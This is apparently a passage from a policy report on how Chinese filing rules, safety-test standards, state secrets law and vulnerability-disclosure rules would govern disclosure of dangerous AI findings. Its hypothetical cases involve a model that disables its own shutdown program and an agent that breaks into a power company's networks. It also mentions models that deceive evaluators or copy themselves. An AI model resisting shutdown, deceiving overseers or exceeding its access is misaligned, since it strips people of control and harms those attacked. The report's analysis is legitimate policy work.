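| How long it takes | Up to 30 working days | About two months on average in Beijing |

Makers of apps that simply call an already filed model register with the local CAC office, which is easier than filing. This could matter for Case B because an agent's ability to break into computers comes partly from the tools and permissions the app maker gives it. If the agent runs on a filed model, the app maker may only have to register.

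### What the public can look up

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Concordia AI counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. These figures count services rather than distinct frontier models, and most of the services' makers are probably far from able to build a model that resists shutdown.

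The CAC's notice of 20 November covers two months of filings in a few lines. It reports 133 new services, including three that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship. It also reports that the details of one existing filing changed, but the text of the notice does not explain the change. Apps already on the market must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product page.

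A headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) announced that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had also completed filing for the company's tablets and laptops. A customer can learn from this and a filing number that the service went through the process, but not how the model scored, which questions it got wrong, or whether officials asked Apple to change anything.

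Anyone can look up filings in the older algorithm register on the official website, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). But the company proposes the text for publication separately from its self-assessment report, and the 2022 rules do not require anyone to publish the report.

The closest thing to a public safety statement is on the product's website. Under the current national standard, providers should disclose the "limitations of the service" there, along with its suitable users and uses and a summary of its models and algorithms. The standard doesn't define a limitation, so a warning that answers may contain mistakes would probably be enough.

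### What the tests measure

That standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a full translation. The standard is voluntary in form, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it, so several large developers helped write the requirements they are assessed against.

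An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk. Multiplying that minimum by the number of risks in each group gives a rough idea of the priorities.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 |
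| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

The first two groups take up three quarters of these 1,130 reserved questions. The first group alone, which covers the political content and much of the plainly illegal content, takes up about 35%. The developer can choose which of the 31 risks the roughly 870 unreserved questions cover.

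To pass, a model must meet several thresholds:

- At least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks, in a sample of at least 1,000 questions.
- It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, in a sample of at least 300.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, again in a sample of at least 300.
- At least 96% of its sampled training data must be acceptable when people check it, and 98% when software does.

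The limit on refusals is meant to stop a cautious developer from passing by having its model decline anything political. The questions a general-purpose model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than refusing.

A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% pass mark. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter the company puts between the model and its users, so the finished service may do better.

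Many of these risks are ordinary concerns elsewhere too. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* names algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. But none of the 31 risks involves loss of control or a dangerous capability as such. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as content that endangers national security or that the law prohibits. A tester would mark that answer as unacceptable, but would not measure how much the model knows about nerve agents or what it could do with laboratory tools. A model that deceives its evaluators or copies itself to another server might score very well, because the test consists of questions and answers.

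The standard also includes some security measures outside the 31 risks. Developers should check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their code and separate the computers that train a model from those that serve it to users. These are sensible precautions against intruders, but they don't test what the model might do on its own.

TC260 told providers in its 2024 document to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this instruction, which the 2025 standard omits. TC260 now covers these dangers in its non-binding governance frameworks.

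Newer work shows little change so far. In July, Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under MIIT was recruiting companies and experts to build a new benchmark, because existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. The plan's dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It also covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard.

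### Models that never reach the Chinese public

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts models that are not offered to the mainland public. The exemption is clearly meant to let laboratories do research without filing every experiment, but it covers much more than research. A company can use an unreleased agent on its own code, or sell a service only to customers abroad, without filing under these measures.

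In Case A, then, the developer has nothing to file when it discovers that its model disables the shutdown program. It does not have to run the standard's tests on the model, and those tests would not have found the problem anyway.

If the developer later decides to launch, the assessment will cover the 31 content risks, and the model may pass on all of them. The developer could still worry about the penalty for hiding "relevant circumstances" when filing. A regulator might well consider resistance to shutdown relevant, particularly now that TC260 has described the same behaviour in its latest framework. But no item in the standard covers it, so a company that had answered every item truthfully would have a reasonable defence. Article 19 also requires providers to explain their training data, models and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help, so an inspector who already suspected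 something could learn a lot.

The interim measures apply to organisations that use generative AI to provide services, including through programming interfaces, but they don't specify whether publishing the parameters of an open-weight model counts as a service. A Chinese developer with its own chatbot will usually have to file that chatbot anyway, but one that only publishes parameters has a better argument that it doesn't need to file.

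### When a filed model turns out to be dangerous

A company must update its algorithm filing within 10 working days of a change in the information it filed. That information consists mainly of the company's name, the service, its field and the type of algorithm, none of which changes when the company learns something alarming about the model. The self-assessment report is arguably filed information too, and the case for updating it would be strong if it had contained a section on deception or loss of control. The standard doesn't call for one, so the report may still be accurate on the subjects it covers. Any duty to report the discovery would more likely come from the product-defect rules in the Cybersecurity Law.

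The standard calls for developers to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update and keep a record, but it does not call for them to send the new results to the CAC. Deep synthesis providers must also carry out a security assessment before adding a new product or function that can shape public opinion. Discovering a flaw in an existing function would not trigger this duty.

Only one of the more than 1,100 filings already on the register changed in September and October 2026. Chinese developers update their models much more often than that. They may register some new versions as new services, so the figure probably understates how much they report to the CAC, but it is little evidence that the agency follows each model closely after launch.

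### What officials must keep to themselves

Article 19 of the interim measures requires organisations and individuals who take part in assessments and inspections to keep any state secrets, commercial secrets or personal information they learn confidential, and not to provide them unlawfully to others. The 2022 algorithm rules protect commercial secrets and personal information in similar terms.

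A developer could easily claim that the test results in its filing are commercial secrets, though not everything in a filing is. Neither set of rules makes an exception for disclosure in the public interest. An official who read a worrying result could still pass it to the police or to MIIT, because the duty of confidentiality forbids only unlawful sharing. The government could then issue a warning under the Cybersecurity Law, but the official could not safely give the report to a journalist or a foreign researcher.

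The confidentiality duty binds officials and evaluators, and nothing in it stops a developer from publishing its own test results.

### How much the state learns from filing

Filing arguably gives the Chinese state an unusually early view of its developers. It is mandatory, it covers every large public chatbot, and officials can try a model and refuse to let it launch. Few other governments can insist on all of that. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng (2024) pointed out that regulators could adapt the same process to more serious risks. For example, if they became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to include them in the self-assessment.

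That remains possible, but two years later the national standard still does not require it. The case against the system is therefore stronger for now. The CAC collects a lot of information about whether chatbots say forbidden things, but through this route it learns very little about whether a model is dangerous in the ways that Xi and TC260 now describe.

Adding new risks to the appendix would be easier than testing for them. The CAC completed 133 filings in two months, or roughly three per working day, and a check of 1,000 answers suits that pace. Finding out whether an agent will break out of a test environment takes specialists, computing power and probably weeks of work on each model. The CAC could reserve such tests for the few developers near the frontier, which seems more realistic than testing everyone. Enforcement would still be a problem. In the introduction to its translation,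 CSET already doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid updates in the Chinese industry.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a full list of the questions that defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse it, and companies would be less candid if competitors could read their reports. But the rules do not require the CAC to publish even overall scores or the most common kinds of failure across all filings, which it could do without exposing any company's secrets.

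Better tests at launch would also not change when developers have to file. A developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before filing anything, and some of the most worrying behaviour may appear during that period. Extending the filing rules to cover it would require narrowing the exemption in Article 2.

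## When a safety finding could become a state secret

The filing rules leave a developer free to publish its own test results. The State Secrets Law could prohibit publication, with far heavier penalties than those for filing late. But a private company's finding becomes a state secret only if an official body, or a company doing classified work, classifies it, and the rules on who may do so are fairly detailed. It is not enough for the finding to be alarming or embarrassing.

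### How classification works

China's legislature revised the state secrets law on 27 February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May. The English text of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) defines state secrets in Article 2 as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that have gone through a legal procedure and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. The Chinese wording, set out in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, requires only that the matter concern national security and interests. Much of the limit on what counts as a state secret therefore comes from the procedure.

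Article 13 lists the fields that state secrets can come from: major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. The secrecy administration can add others. The science and technology item covers only "secrets concerning science and technology", a circular definition that does not take in the whole AI industry. Information in any of these fields can be a state secret only if leaking it could harm national security and interests.

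Officials look up the details in lists that name each kind of secret in a field, with its level and duration. Under Article 8 of the secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules, officials circulate these lists only to those concerned, and a list can itself be secret. A developer may therefore be unable to check whether the list for its field mentions dangerous AI models.

| Level | Harm a leak would cause | Longest normal period | Lowest-ranking state body with power to classify |
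|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Provincial |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | City |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | City |

Article 20 of the law sets the secrecy periods, and Article 17 sets the powers to classify. Officials can extend a period before it runs out. State bodies can also authorise others to classify information, and each authorisation normally lasts no more than five years. An organisation can apply for this power if it often produces secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over the past three years. A laboratory with steady military work might qualify, but an ordinary chatbot company would not. Under Article 2 of the same rules, only state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets can classify information.

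Article 29 of the 2025 rules excludes four kinds of matter from classification:

- matters that the public needs to know about or take part in
- work secrets, commercial secrets and private personal matters
- matters already lawfully public, or whose circulation nobody can control
- matters that laws or national rules require someone to disclose

The second exclusion should protect most findings by private developers, since an unpublished test result is normally a commercial secret. China's new trade secret regulations, in force since 1 June 2026, strengthen that argument because they explicitly cover data and algorithms for the first time (Cheng, 2026, *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*). The third exclusion helps developers of open-weight models. If anyone can download a model and reproduce the dangerous behaviour, officials will struggle to limit who knows about it.

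The last exclusion is of limited use because no Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to publish a safety finding. The first could matter a great deal if a model endangered its users, but the authorities would decide whether the public needed to know.

### What happens when the status is unclear

The State Council's implementing regulations favour secrecy while a classification question is unresolved. They took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Under Article 25, a body that thinks something meets the legal test for a state secret, but cannot find it on a list, must provisionally choose a secrecy level and protect the material. It then has 10 working days to refer the question to the secrecy administration, which has another 10 to decide. If two bodies disagree about something already classified,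 Article 26 requires them to apply the highest proposed level until the dispute is settled.

These procedures are for state bodies and organisations that handle secrets. They give an ordinary AI company no right to an advance ruling that a finding is safe to publish. The company can ask the CAC informally, but these articles don't require the CAC to answer by any date.

Officials can also decide whether material is a state secret after it has been disclosed. Under Article 63 of the regulations, local investigators in a leak case ask the provincial secrecy administration to appraise whether the material was a state secret or "intelligence", a wider category in criminal law. The administration has 30 days to answer, which can be extended by another 30. The State Council's gazette for June 2026 lists new Provisions on the Identification of State Secrets, which probably concern this appraisal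 procedure. An appraisal is supposed to apply the existing lists and rules, not create a secret retrospectively. Still, a company that published an unmarked document might learn how officials classify it only during an investigation.

Article 34 of the law requires network operators to manage what their users post. If a post appears to leak a state secret, the operator must immediately stop transmitting it, without waiting for confirmation, keep the records and report it to the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities. It must delete the information when one of those authorities tells it to.

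Article 39 of the regulations adds a complaints system and an emergency plan for leaks. A company that fails to take remedial measures after a leak, or refuses to cooperate with an investigation, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Responsible managers can each be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A platform hosting a researcher's account of a dangerous model therefore has an incentive to remove it before checking whether it reveals a state secret. The platform might also belong to an AI developer.

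### Four ways a private developer's finding could be covered

A safety finding could most clearly become a state secret through a classified contract. Companies need a secrecy licence for some classified work, including weapons research and the integration of classified computer systems. For other classified work, Article 49 of the regulations requires the state body to check that the company can protect secrets, and the two sides must sign a confidentiality agreement. Article 47 normally requires staff on such work to be Chinese nationals.

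Suppose a developer adapts its model for a classified command system and finds that the model ignores an order to stop. A report on the test would probably elaborate on something already classified, so Article 18 would require the company to classify the report at the same level, even if the company has no classification power of its own.

The secrecy does not necessarily extend to the company's other work. If the developer reproduces the behaviour in its commercial model without using anything from the contract, the second result does not summarise, compile or elaborate a classified matter, and Article 29 of the 2025 rules says that such results should not inherit a classification. The contract might still impose wider restrictions, and a company that wants more military work has a reason not to risk publishing the result.

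State funding is a weaker basis for classification, because an ordinary grant does not make the results secret. The text supports classification on this basis only if somebody has classified the project or its subject matter. The rules do recognise classified research projects, and universities have long had special arrangements for them. Under 2016 rules on classified graduate students and theses, the supervisor of a classified thesis should in principle hold clearance, and students should normally see only the lowest level of secret. So a finding from a classified project at a state laboratory could stay out of the literature for years.

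Article 42 of the regulations also requires a state laboratory that handles secrets to review each publication before release, which could delay even an unclassified finding. A start-up with no classified work does not have this legal duty, so this is one of the few places where ownership could directly affect disclosure.

Third, the finding could overlap with military or cyber capability. A test showing that a model can break into well-defended networks is both a safety finding and evidence of a useful weapon. Defence and science are both on the Article 13 list, and the Central Military Commission sets the scope of military secrets. Under Article 35 of the 2025 rules, officials could also treat combined data as secret when it reaches "a certain precision or scale", even if the individual pieces are not secret. A detailed map of weaknesses that an AI agent had found across Chinese power companies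 might well qualify.

None of this automatically makes a private company's capability test a state secret. Without a classified contract, an official decision or access to the relevant list, any claim that such a test is already covered is conjecture. But the conjecture is reasonable, and a developer would be foolish to ignore it when the result concerns attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

The last route begins when the developer reports the finding. The CAC can classify documents it produces, such as an assessment of the danger or a response plan, if they meet the legal test. A police investigation could fall under the item on criminal offences. If the CAC then gave the developer part of its classified assessment, the developer would have to protect that part.

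It is less clear that the CAC could classify the developer's original test results. Article 19 of the law covers secrets that a state body or secrecy-handling organisation "produces", and the developer produced these results before the CAC saw them. The CAC might refer them to the secrecy administration as an unclear case, or bring the developer into a classified investigation. The law does not explicitly allow the CAC to make any private report secret simply by receiving it. But a developer told by the CAC to treat its results as secret is unlikely to contest the instruction on that ground.

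### Work secrets

Article 64 protects a second category, *work secrets*. These are matters that a state body or organisation handling secrets produces or obtains in its work, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Because the definition includes matters a state body obtains, CAC officials could treat their copy of a developer's report as a work secret without having to decide whether it threatens national security.

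The drafting history suggests that legislators wanted flexibility. According to NPC Observer's comparison, the October 2023 draft described the harm as obstructing official work or adversely affecting national security or the public interest. The final version replaced this with "certain adverse effects" and left the details to separate rules. Political embarrassment could easily meet the final wording, though it might not have met the draft's.

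Lawyers for foreign businesses have mostly worried about this kind of vagueness. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the 2024 changes as modernisation, but points out that the law does not clearly define work secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that continuing ambiguity in the law as a whole gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute. On that view, a company may avoid talking about anything it has discussed with officials, because it can't tell what counts as secret.

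*Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, a commentary by Geotechnopolit in the Geopolitechs newsletter, argues that these fears are overblown. Work secrets were already in the 2005 Civil Servant Law, and the commentary compares them to the American category of controlled unclassified information. The duty to protect them applies to state bodies and their staff, not to the public or businesses. Dang's *South China Morning Post* article, *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector*, also presents the implementing regulations as aimed at officials, with tighter screening and travel restrictions.

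Geotechnopolit has the better reading of Article 64. A company that sends its findings to the CAC does not lose the right to publish its own copy just because the CAC has filed the report as a work secret. But Geotechnopolit also concedes that the term "work secret" adds ambiguity, and it identifies one case in which companies do have a duty of secrecy. The revised Counterespionage Law requires organisations and citizens to keep the counter-espionage work secrets they know. If state security officers visited a developer to ask whether foreigners had seen its test results, the developer might not be allowed to discuss the visit.

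The separate national rules promised in Article 64 do not appear to be public as of early December 2026, although officials may have issued them internally. Article 73 of the 2024 regulations partly fills the gap. It requires central state bodies to draw up lists of work secrets for their own fields and provides for disciplinary action against those responsible for serious leaks.

Local governments are also applying the category of work secrets. Henan province's secrecy measures, in force since 1 February 2026, require officials to protect work secrets under "relevant national provisions". When a state secret is declassified, officials must also convert it into a work secret if it meets the conditions, and nobody may then publish it without the consent of the body that first classified it. An official report on an AI incident could therefore remain unpublished after its classification period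 ends.

### Espionage and criminal penalties

The revised Counterespionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, covers more than classified information. Article 4 counts stealing, buying or illegally supplying state secrets and intelligence as espionage when a foreign organisation or person is behind it, or when someone in China colludes with them. The 2023 revision extended this to "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) treats the law as part of the same effort as the revised secrecy law.

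That addition could cover test results that nobody has classified. A disclosure is espionage only if the information is supplied illegally and there is a foreign connection of the kind Article 4 describes. A developer that privately sends a foreign laboratory detailed results on attacking Chinese networks is much closer to meeting those conditions than one that posts a general safety report on its website. If the conduct falls short of a crime, Article 54 allows fines on companies and up to 15 days' detention for individuals.

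The Criminal Law contains the more serious penalties.

| Offence | Article | Ordinary range | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a state secret, deliberately or through negligence, in serious circumstances | 398 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Obtaining a state secret by theft, spying or purchase | 282 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Obtaining state secrets or intelligence for someone abroad, or illegally supplying them | 111 | 5 to 10 years, or up to 5 in minor cases | 10 years to life |

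Article 398 mainly covers officials, but courts can apply it to others at their discretion. Under Article 113, supplying secrets abroad can carry the death penalty in the most extreme cases.

Article 111 is the larger danger for a company because it also covers intelligence, which the Supreme People's Court defined in a 2001 interpretation as matters that concern national security and interests and that are not yet public, or should not become public under the relevant rules. Someone can commit the offence with a document that has no classification mark if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests, so a developer cannot assume that an unmarked file is safe to send abroad.

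Two older cases show that these concepts can apply to commercial technical work. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over Chinese oil industry information, including a database of the locations of more than 30,000 wells. Xue had arranged its purchase for his employer, the American consultancy IHS. He argued that oil companies elsewhere publish this kind of data.

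The second case involved a Shanghai technology company that used equipment set up along China's high-speed railways to collect signals for a foreign client. The company apparently saw the job as a commercial contract, but the secrecy administration determined that the data was intelligence. Chinese state television reported in April 2022 that state security officers had arrested three people on 31 December 2021 on suspicion of illegally supplying the data abroad.

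Both cases involved passing information about strategically important Chinese industries to foreign customers. Neither involved a company publishing a fault in its own product, so they are weak evidence that a developer would be prosecuted for publishing a safety report. They are better evidence of the legal risk in transferring data privately, especially if the data includes an agent's logs describing the railways, power stations or telecoms networks it has entered.

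### How uncertainty can silence a company

Publishing a safety finding mostly benefits others, such as competitors that use it to fix their own models, but the developer bears a small risk of severe consequences. If an official decides that the report exposed something sensitive, the developer could lose its access to regulators, and an employee could go to prison. A sensible manager might therefore delay publication even if their lawyer thought the legal risk was only 1%.

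Asking for permission to publish a paper may not help, because the official who receives the request gains little from approving it and might prefer to consult another agency or not answer. The paper then remains unpublished even though no one has classified anything. A junior employee who anticipates this may never propose a paper.

Official publicity encourages a broad view of secrecy. In an April 2026 essay for National Security Education Day, Ren Kai wrote that there are no "outsiders" in keeping state secrets and that secrecy work should cover every area into which national security expands. He criticised people who think secrecy concerns only state bodies and cleared staff. Chinese leaders already describe AI as a national security matter, so an AI company could easily conclude that the essay applies to it. The essay does not change who may classify a document, but many employees will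 see official publicity about secrecy before they read Article 17.

The amount of AI research published in China suggests that secrecy law doesn't deter everyone from working on AI safety. Chinese companies and universities publish most of their AI research freely, including technical papers and open-weight models that foreigners can examine, and officials promote much of this work. TC260 has also published descriptions of models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators.

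That reply refutes the strongest version of the argument, but it leaves open what happens to a small number of unusually sensitive findings. A paper on a general method for detecting deception is much safer to publish than one showing that the company's next flagship model deceived its own engineers, especially if the deception involved a cyberattack. The absence of prosecutions doesn't settle the question either, because officials would have nothing to prosecute if a company had decided not to disclose such a finding.

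The effect of secrecy law on disclosure is hard to measure because companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Even in countries with narrower secrecy laws, they prefer not to publicize their models' failures. Uncertainty about what counts as a state secret probably has little effect on disclosure of ordinary Chinese AI research, but a serious effect on disclosure of findings about cyber or military capability. For findings between these extremes, it gives developers that already wanted to stay silent a respectable reason to do so.

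### Applying the rules to the two cases

In Case A, if the company is private and has no classified work, the finding is probably a commercial secret. The State Secrets Law gives the developer no power to classify it and does not require official permission to publish it.

A finding that a model resists shutdown could become a state secret if the company built the model under a classified contract, or if the test was part of a classified project at a state laboratory. The risk could also rise if the tests showed more than resistance to shutdown, for example if the model escaped using a new method of attack that worked on Chinese government systems. The developer could still publish that its model resisted control, but publishing the method would be much riskier. A cautious company might withhold both, because a short report without details would lead to questions it did not want to answer.

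Once the developer reports to the CAC, officials could classify their own assessment or treat the report as a work secret in their files. Neither step clearly prevents the developer from publishing its original results. A developer that published first could rely on the exclusion for matters already lawfully public, but it would also surprise its regulator, and few Chinese companies are likely to think the legal protection is worth that.

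Case B is harder to keep entirely secret. Officials are not allowed to classify what the law requires the online retailer to tell its customers. The company in Singapore can publish its own evidence, and Chinese officials have little control over who reads it.

Details of how the agent interrupted the electricity supply, however, could become secret if they match an item on an official secrecy list, or if an agency classifies its investigation. The attack path and the power company's name might then be withheld even if the break-in itself remained public knowledge.

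The agent could also have copied a classified document from the power company into the developer's logs. The developer would then hold a state secret despite never having had a state contract. Article 28 of the law forbids illegally obtaining or holding classified material, and Article 47 requires anyone who discovers a leak to take remedial measures and promptly report it to the organisation concerned. Before showing the logs to an outside investigator, the developer would need to isolate them and contact the authorities. It might not know which files were classified, so it would probably have to isolate all of them, including the records that would best explain why its agent carried out the attack.

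## Software vulnerability rules as the closest precedent

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds one has much the same problem as an AI developer with a worrying test result. People at risk would benefit from knowing, but the details would also help anyone who wanted to do harm, and the maker needs time to fix the flaw. Since 2021 China has had detailed rules on who may be told about a software flaw and in what order. It has no equivalent rules for AI models, so the software rules are probably the best guide to how Chinese regulators would want a developer to handle a safety finding.

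### The 2021 provisions

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that makes network hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, assess the possible harm and fix it. It has two days to report the flaw to MIIT's vulnerability platform. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier. It must also warn its customers, including manufacturers that build on its product, and help them if they need to act.

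According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the report has to give the product's name, model and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, and what harm it could do and how widely. The company has to report the flaw even if nobody has exploited it. The four-hour deadline for cybersecurity incidents is shorter, but it applies only after an incident has occurred.

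People who find flaws in somebody else's product are in a different position. Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes, only "encourages" them to report. But Duan and Xie list strict limits on what they can do with the information:

- They must not publish a flaw before the maker has taken measures to fix it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter jointly with the maker and report it to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then take charge of publication.
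- When they do publish, they must include the fix or some precautions.
- They must not reveal details of flaws in systems that a network operator is currently using.
- They must not deliberately exaggerate the danger.
- They must not release tools made for exploiting the flaw.
- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish at all.
- They must not give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

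Security researchers in other countries also usually give the maker time to prepare a fix, but they often set a deadline (Google's Project Zero typically allows 90 days) and publish when it passes. The Chinese provisions set no deadline, so a maker that never fixes a flaw can indefinitely prevent the finder from publishing it unless the two ministries decide otherwise.

Early English-language coverage made the rules sound even stricter than they were. The Record reported that Article 4 made it illegal to collect, sell or publish information on vulnerabilities, which would have outlawed most security research in China. According to Duan and Xie's summary, the article bans only doing so *illegally*. In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, Schneier (2021) wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, but Article 6 does not go that far. He correctly noted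 that researchers could still tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its own product.

Lawyers still disagree about whether companies that merely use a product must report its flaws to MIIT within two days. Duan and Xie say network operators must repair flaws in their own systems, but that only makers have the two-day reporting duty. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, say network operators have it too. For example, a bank might discover that an AI agent it bought will give customer files to anyone who asks in the right way. On the first reading, the bank must fix its own systems and is encouraged to tell the agent's maker. On the second, it must also tell MIIT within two days.

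### Publishing security information

Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to publication more broadly. Anyone who carries out security testing or risk assessment, or who releases information to the public about vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks or intrusions, must follow "relevant national regulations". Older commentary calls this Article 26, its number until January 2026. Inside Privacy (2019) pointed out that the article does not specify which regulations apply or whom it covers.

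Regulators tried to fill in the details in 2019 with two sets of draft rules. MIIT published the first, on managing vulnerabilities, in June, and the 2021 provisions later dealt with the same subject. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has the text of the June draft. The CAC published the second, on "cybersecurity threat information", in November. It is more relevant to AI incidents because it covered attacks and intrusions as well as flaws.

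New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the November draft in full. The draft would have banned publishing malicious code, leaked data, or enough detail to repeat an attack from start to finish. Anyone publishing news of an attack would first have had to report the attack to the police. Publishers would also have had to notify officials before releasing overview reports about a region or an important industry, such as energy or finance. The CAC explained that publishers would not need its approval for these reports. They would have needed approval to put the words "early warning" in a title.

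The draft was more permissive than the 2021 provisions in one respect. It would have required anyone who found a weakness in a particular network to seek the operator's written opinion before publishing, unless they had reported the weakness to the authorities at least 30 days earlier. An uncooperative operator could therefore have delayed publication by only about a month.

The CAC seems never to have adopted this draft. The comment period closed on 19 December 2019, and no final version appears to be public seven years later. The draft therefore doesn't bind anyone, although a cautious company might still treat it as a sign of what the CAC wants. The 2021 provisions now supply much of the detail for vulnerabilities, but it is harder to say which "relevant national regulations" a company would have to follow when publishing an account of a break-in by an AI agent.

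The penalties for breaking the publication rules have risen. According to Duan and Xie, in 2021 a violator could be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if they refused to correct the breach or it had severe consequences. Under Article 65 of the amended law, in CSET's translation, regulators can impose that fine straight away. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 1 million yuan for a refusal or a serious case, and officials can also close a website or revoke a business licence. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the maximum is 10 million yuan. A maker that fails to report a flaw in its own product faces the same maximum under Article 62.

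### The Log4j case

The provisions had been in force for less than three months when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take complete control of vulnerable systems. Log4j is a free program that a huge number of applications use to record their activity. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain it.

ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* gives most of the dates:

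- On 24 November 2021, Chen told Apache.
- On 6 December, according to SecurityWeek, Apache released an official patch. Attackers had probably begun exploiting the flaw before then.
- On 9 December, a third party told MIIT.
- On 22 December, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended its cybersecurity information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

The Hindu reported that MIIT would then reassess the partnership based on what Alibaba Cloud had done to improve. The press reports mention no fine. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, wrote that losing the ministry's support could hurt the cloud business but that the cost was hard to estimate. The embarrassment of public punishment may have mattered more to Alibaba than the partnership did.

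It is less clear what Alibaba Cloud had done wrong. Developing Telecoms' *China suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* repeats China Daily's explanation that the company reported late and failed to support the ministry's work on vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek, drawing on the South China Morning Post, wrote that the government was displeased at not being told first. *China's MIIT Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Cloud for Six Months* (Ng, 2021) says the company missed a two-day deadline in the Data Security Law, but that deadline is in the 2021 provisions. The article also repeats a Chinese report that Alibaba Cloud itself told MIIT after 15 days. That would be 9 December, when other reports say a third party told the ministry.

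Duan and Xie read the provisions as requiring Log4j's maker, Apache, to report the flaw, but only encouraging Alibaba Cloud to do so. The provisions explicitly allowed telling a foreign maker about a flaw in its own product. MIIT could have replied that Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, which would have made the company a maker too. It could also have relied on the terms of the partnership, which were separate from the provisions. Alibaba Cloud did not contest the suspension. It said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

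The lesson for an AI developer is probably to tell the ministry no later than anyone abroad, whatever the text of the rules says. Chen's report allowed Apache to fix a flaw that endangered computers worldwide, including in China, and MIIT still punished his employer. The punishment was mild, however, and MIIT's complaint was that the company hadn't reported the flaw to it. Nobody appears to have punished Chen or the company for telling Apache.

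### Where the reports go

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces what happens to vulnerability reports after they reach MIIT. It draws on official handbooks, the membership lists of several databases and the number of flaws each database published. Cary and Del Rosso could see little of MIIT's own database directly. It closes overnight and admits only Chinese citizens with a local phone number.

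MIIT must pass the reports to the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response centre. The centre shares information about the flaws with partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, a known military contractor and a university research centre that studies both attack and defence. Cary and Del Rosso argue that these organisations would be negligent if they did not also use the reports for hacking. That is a reasonable inference about intelligence agencies, but Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any particular flaw from MIIT to an attack.

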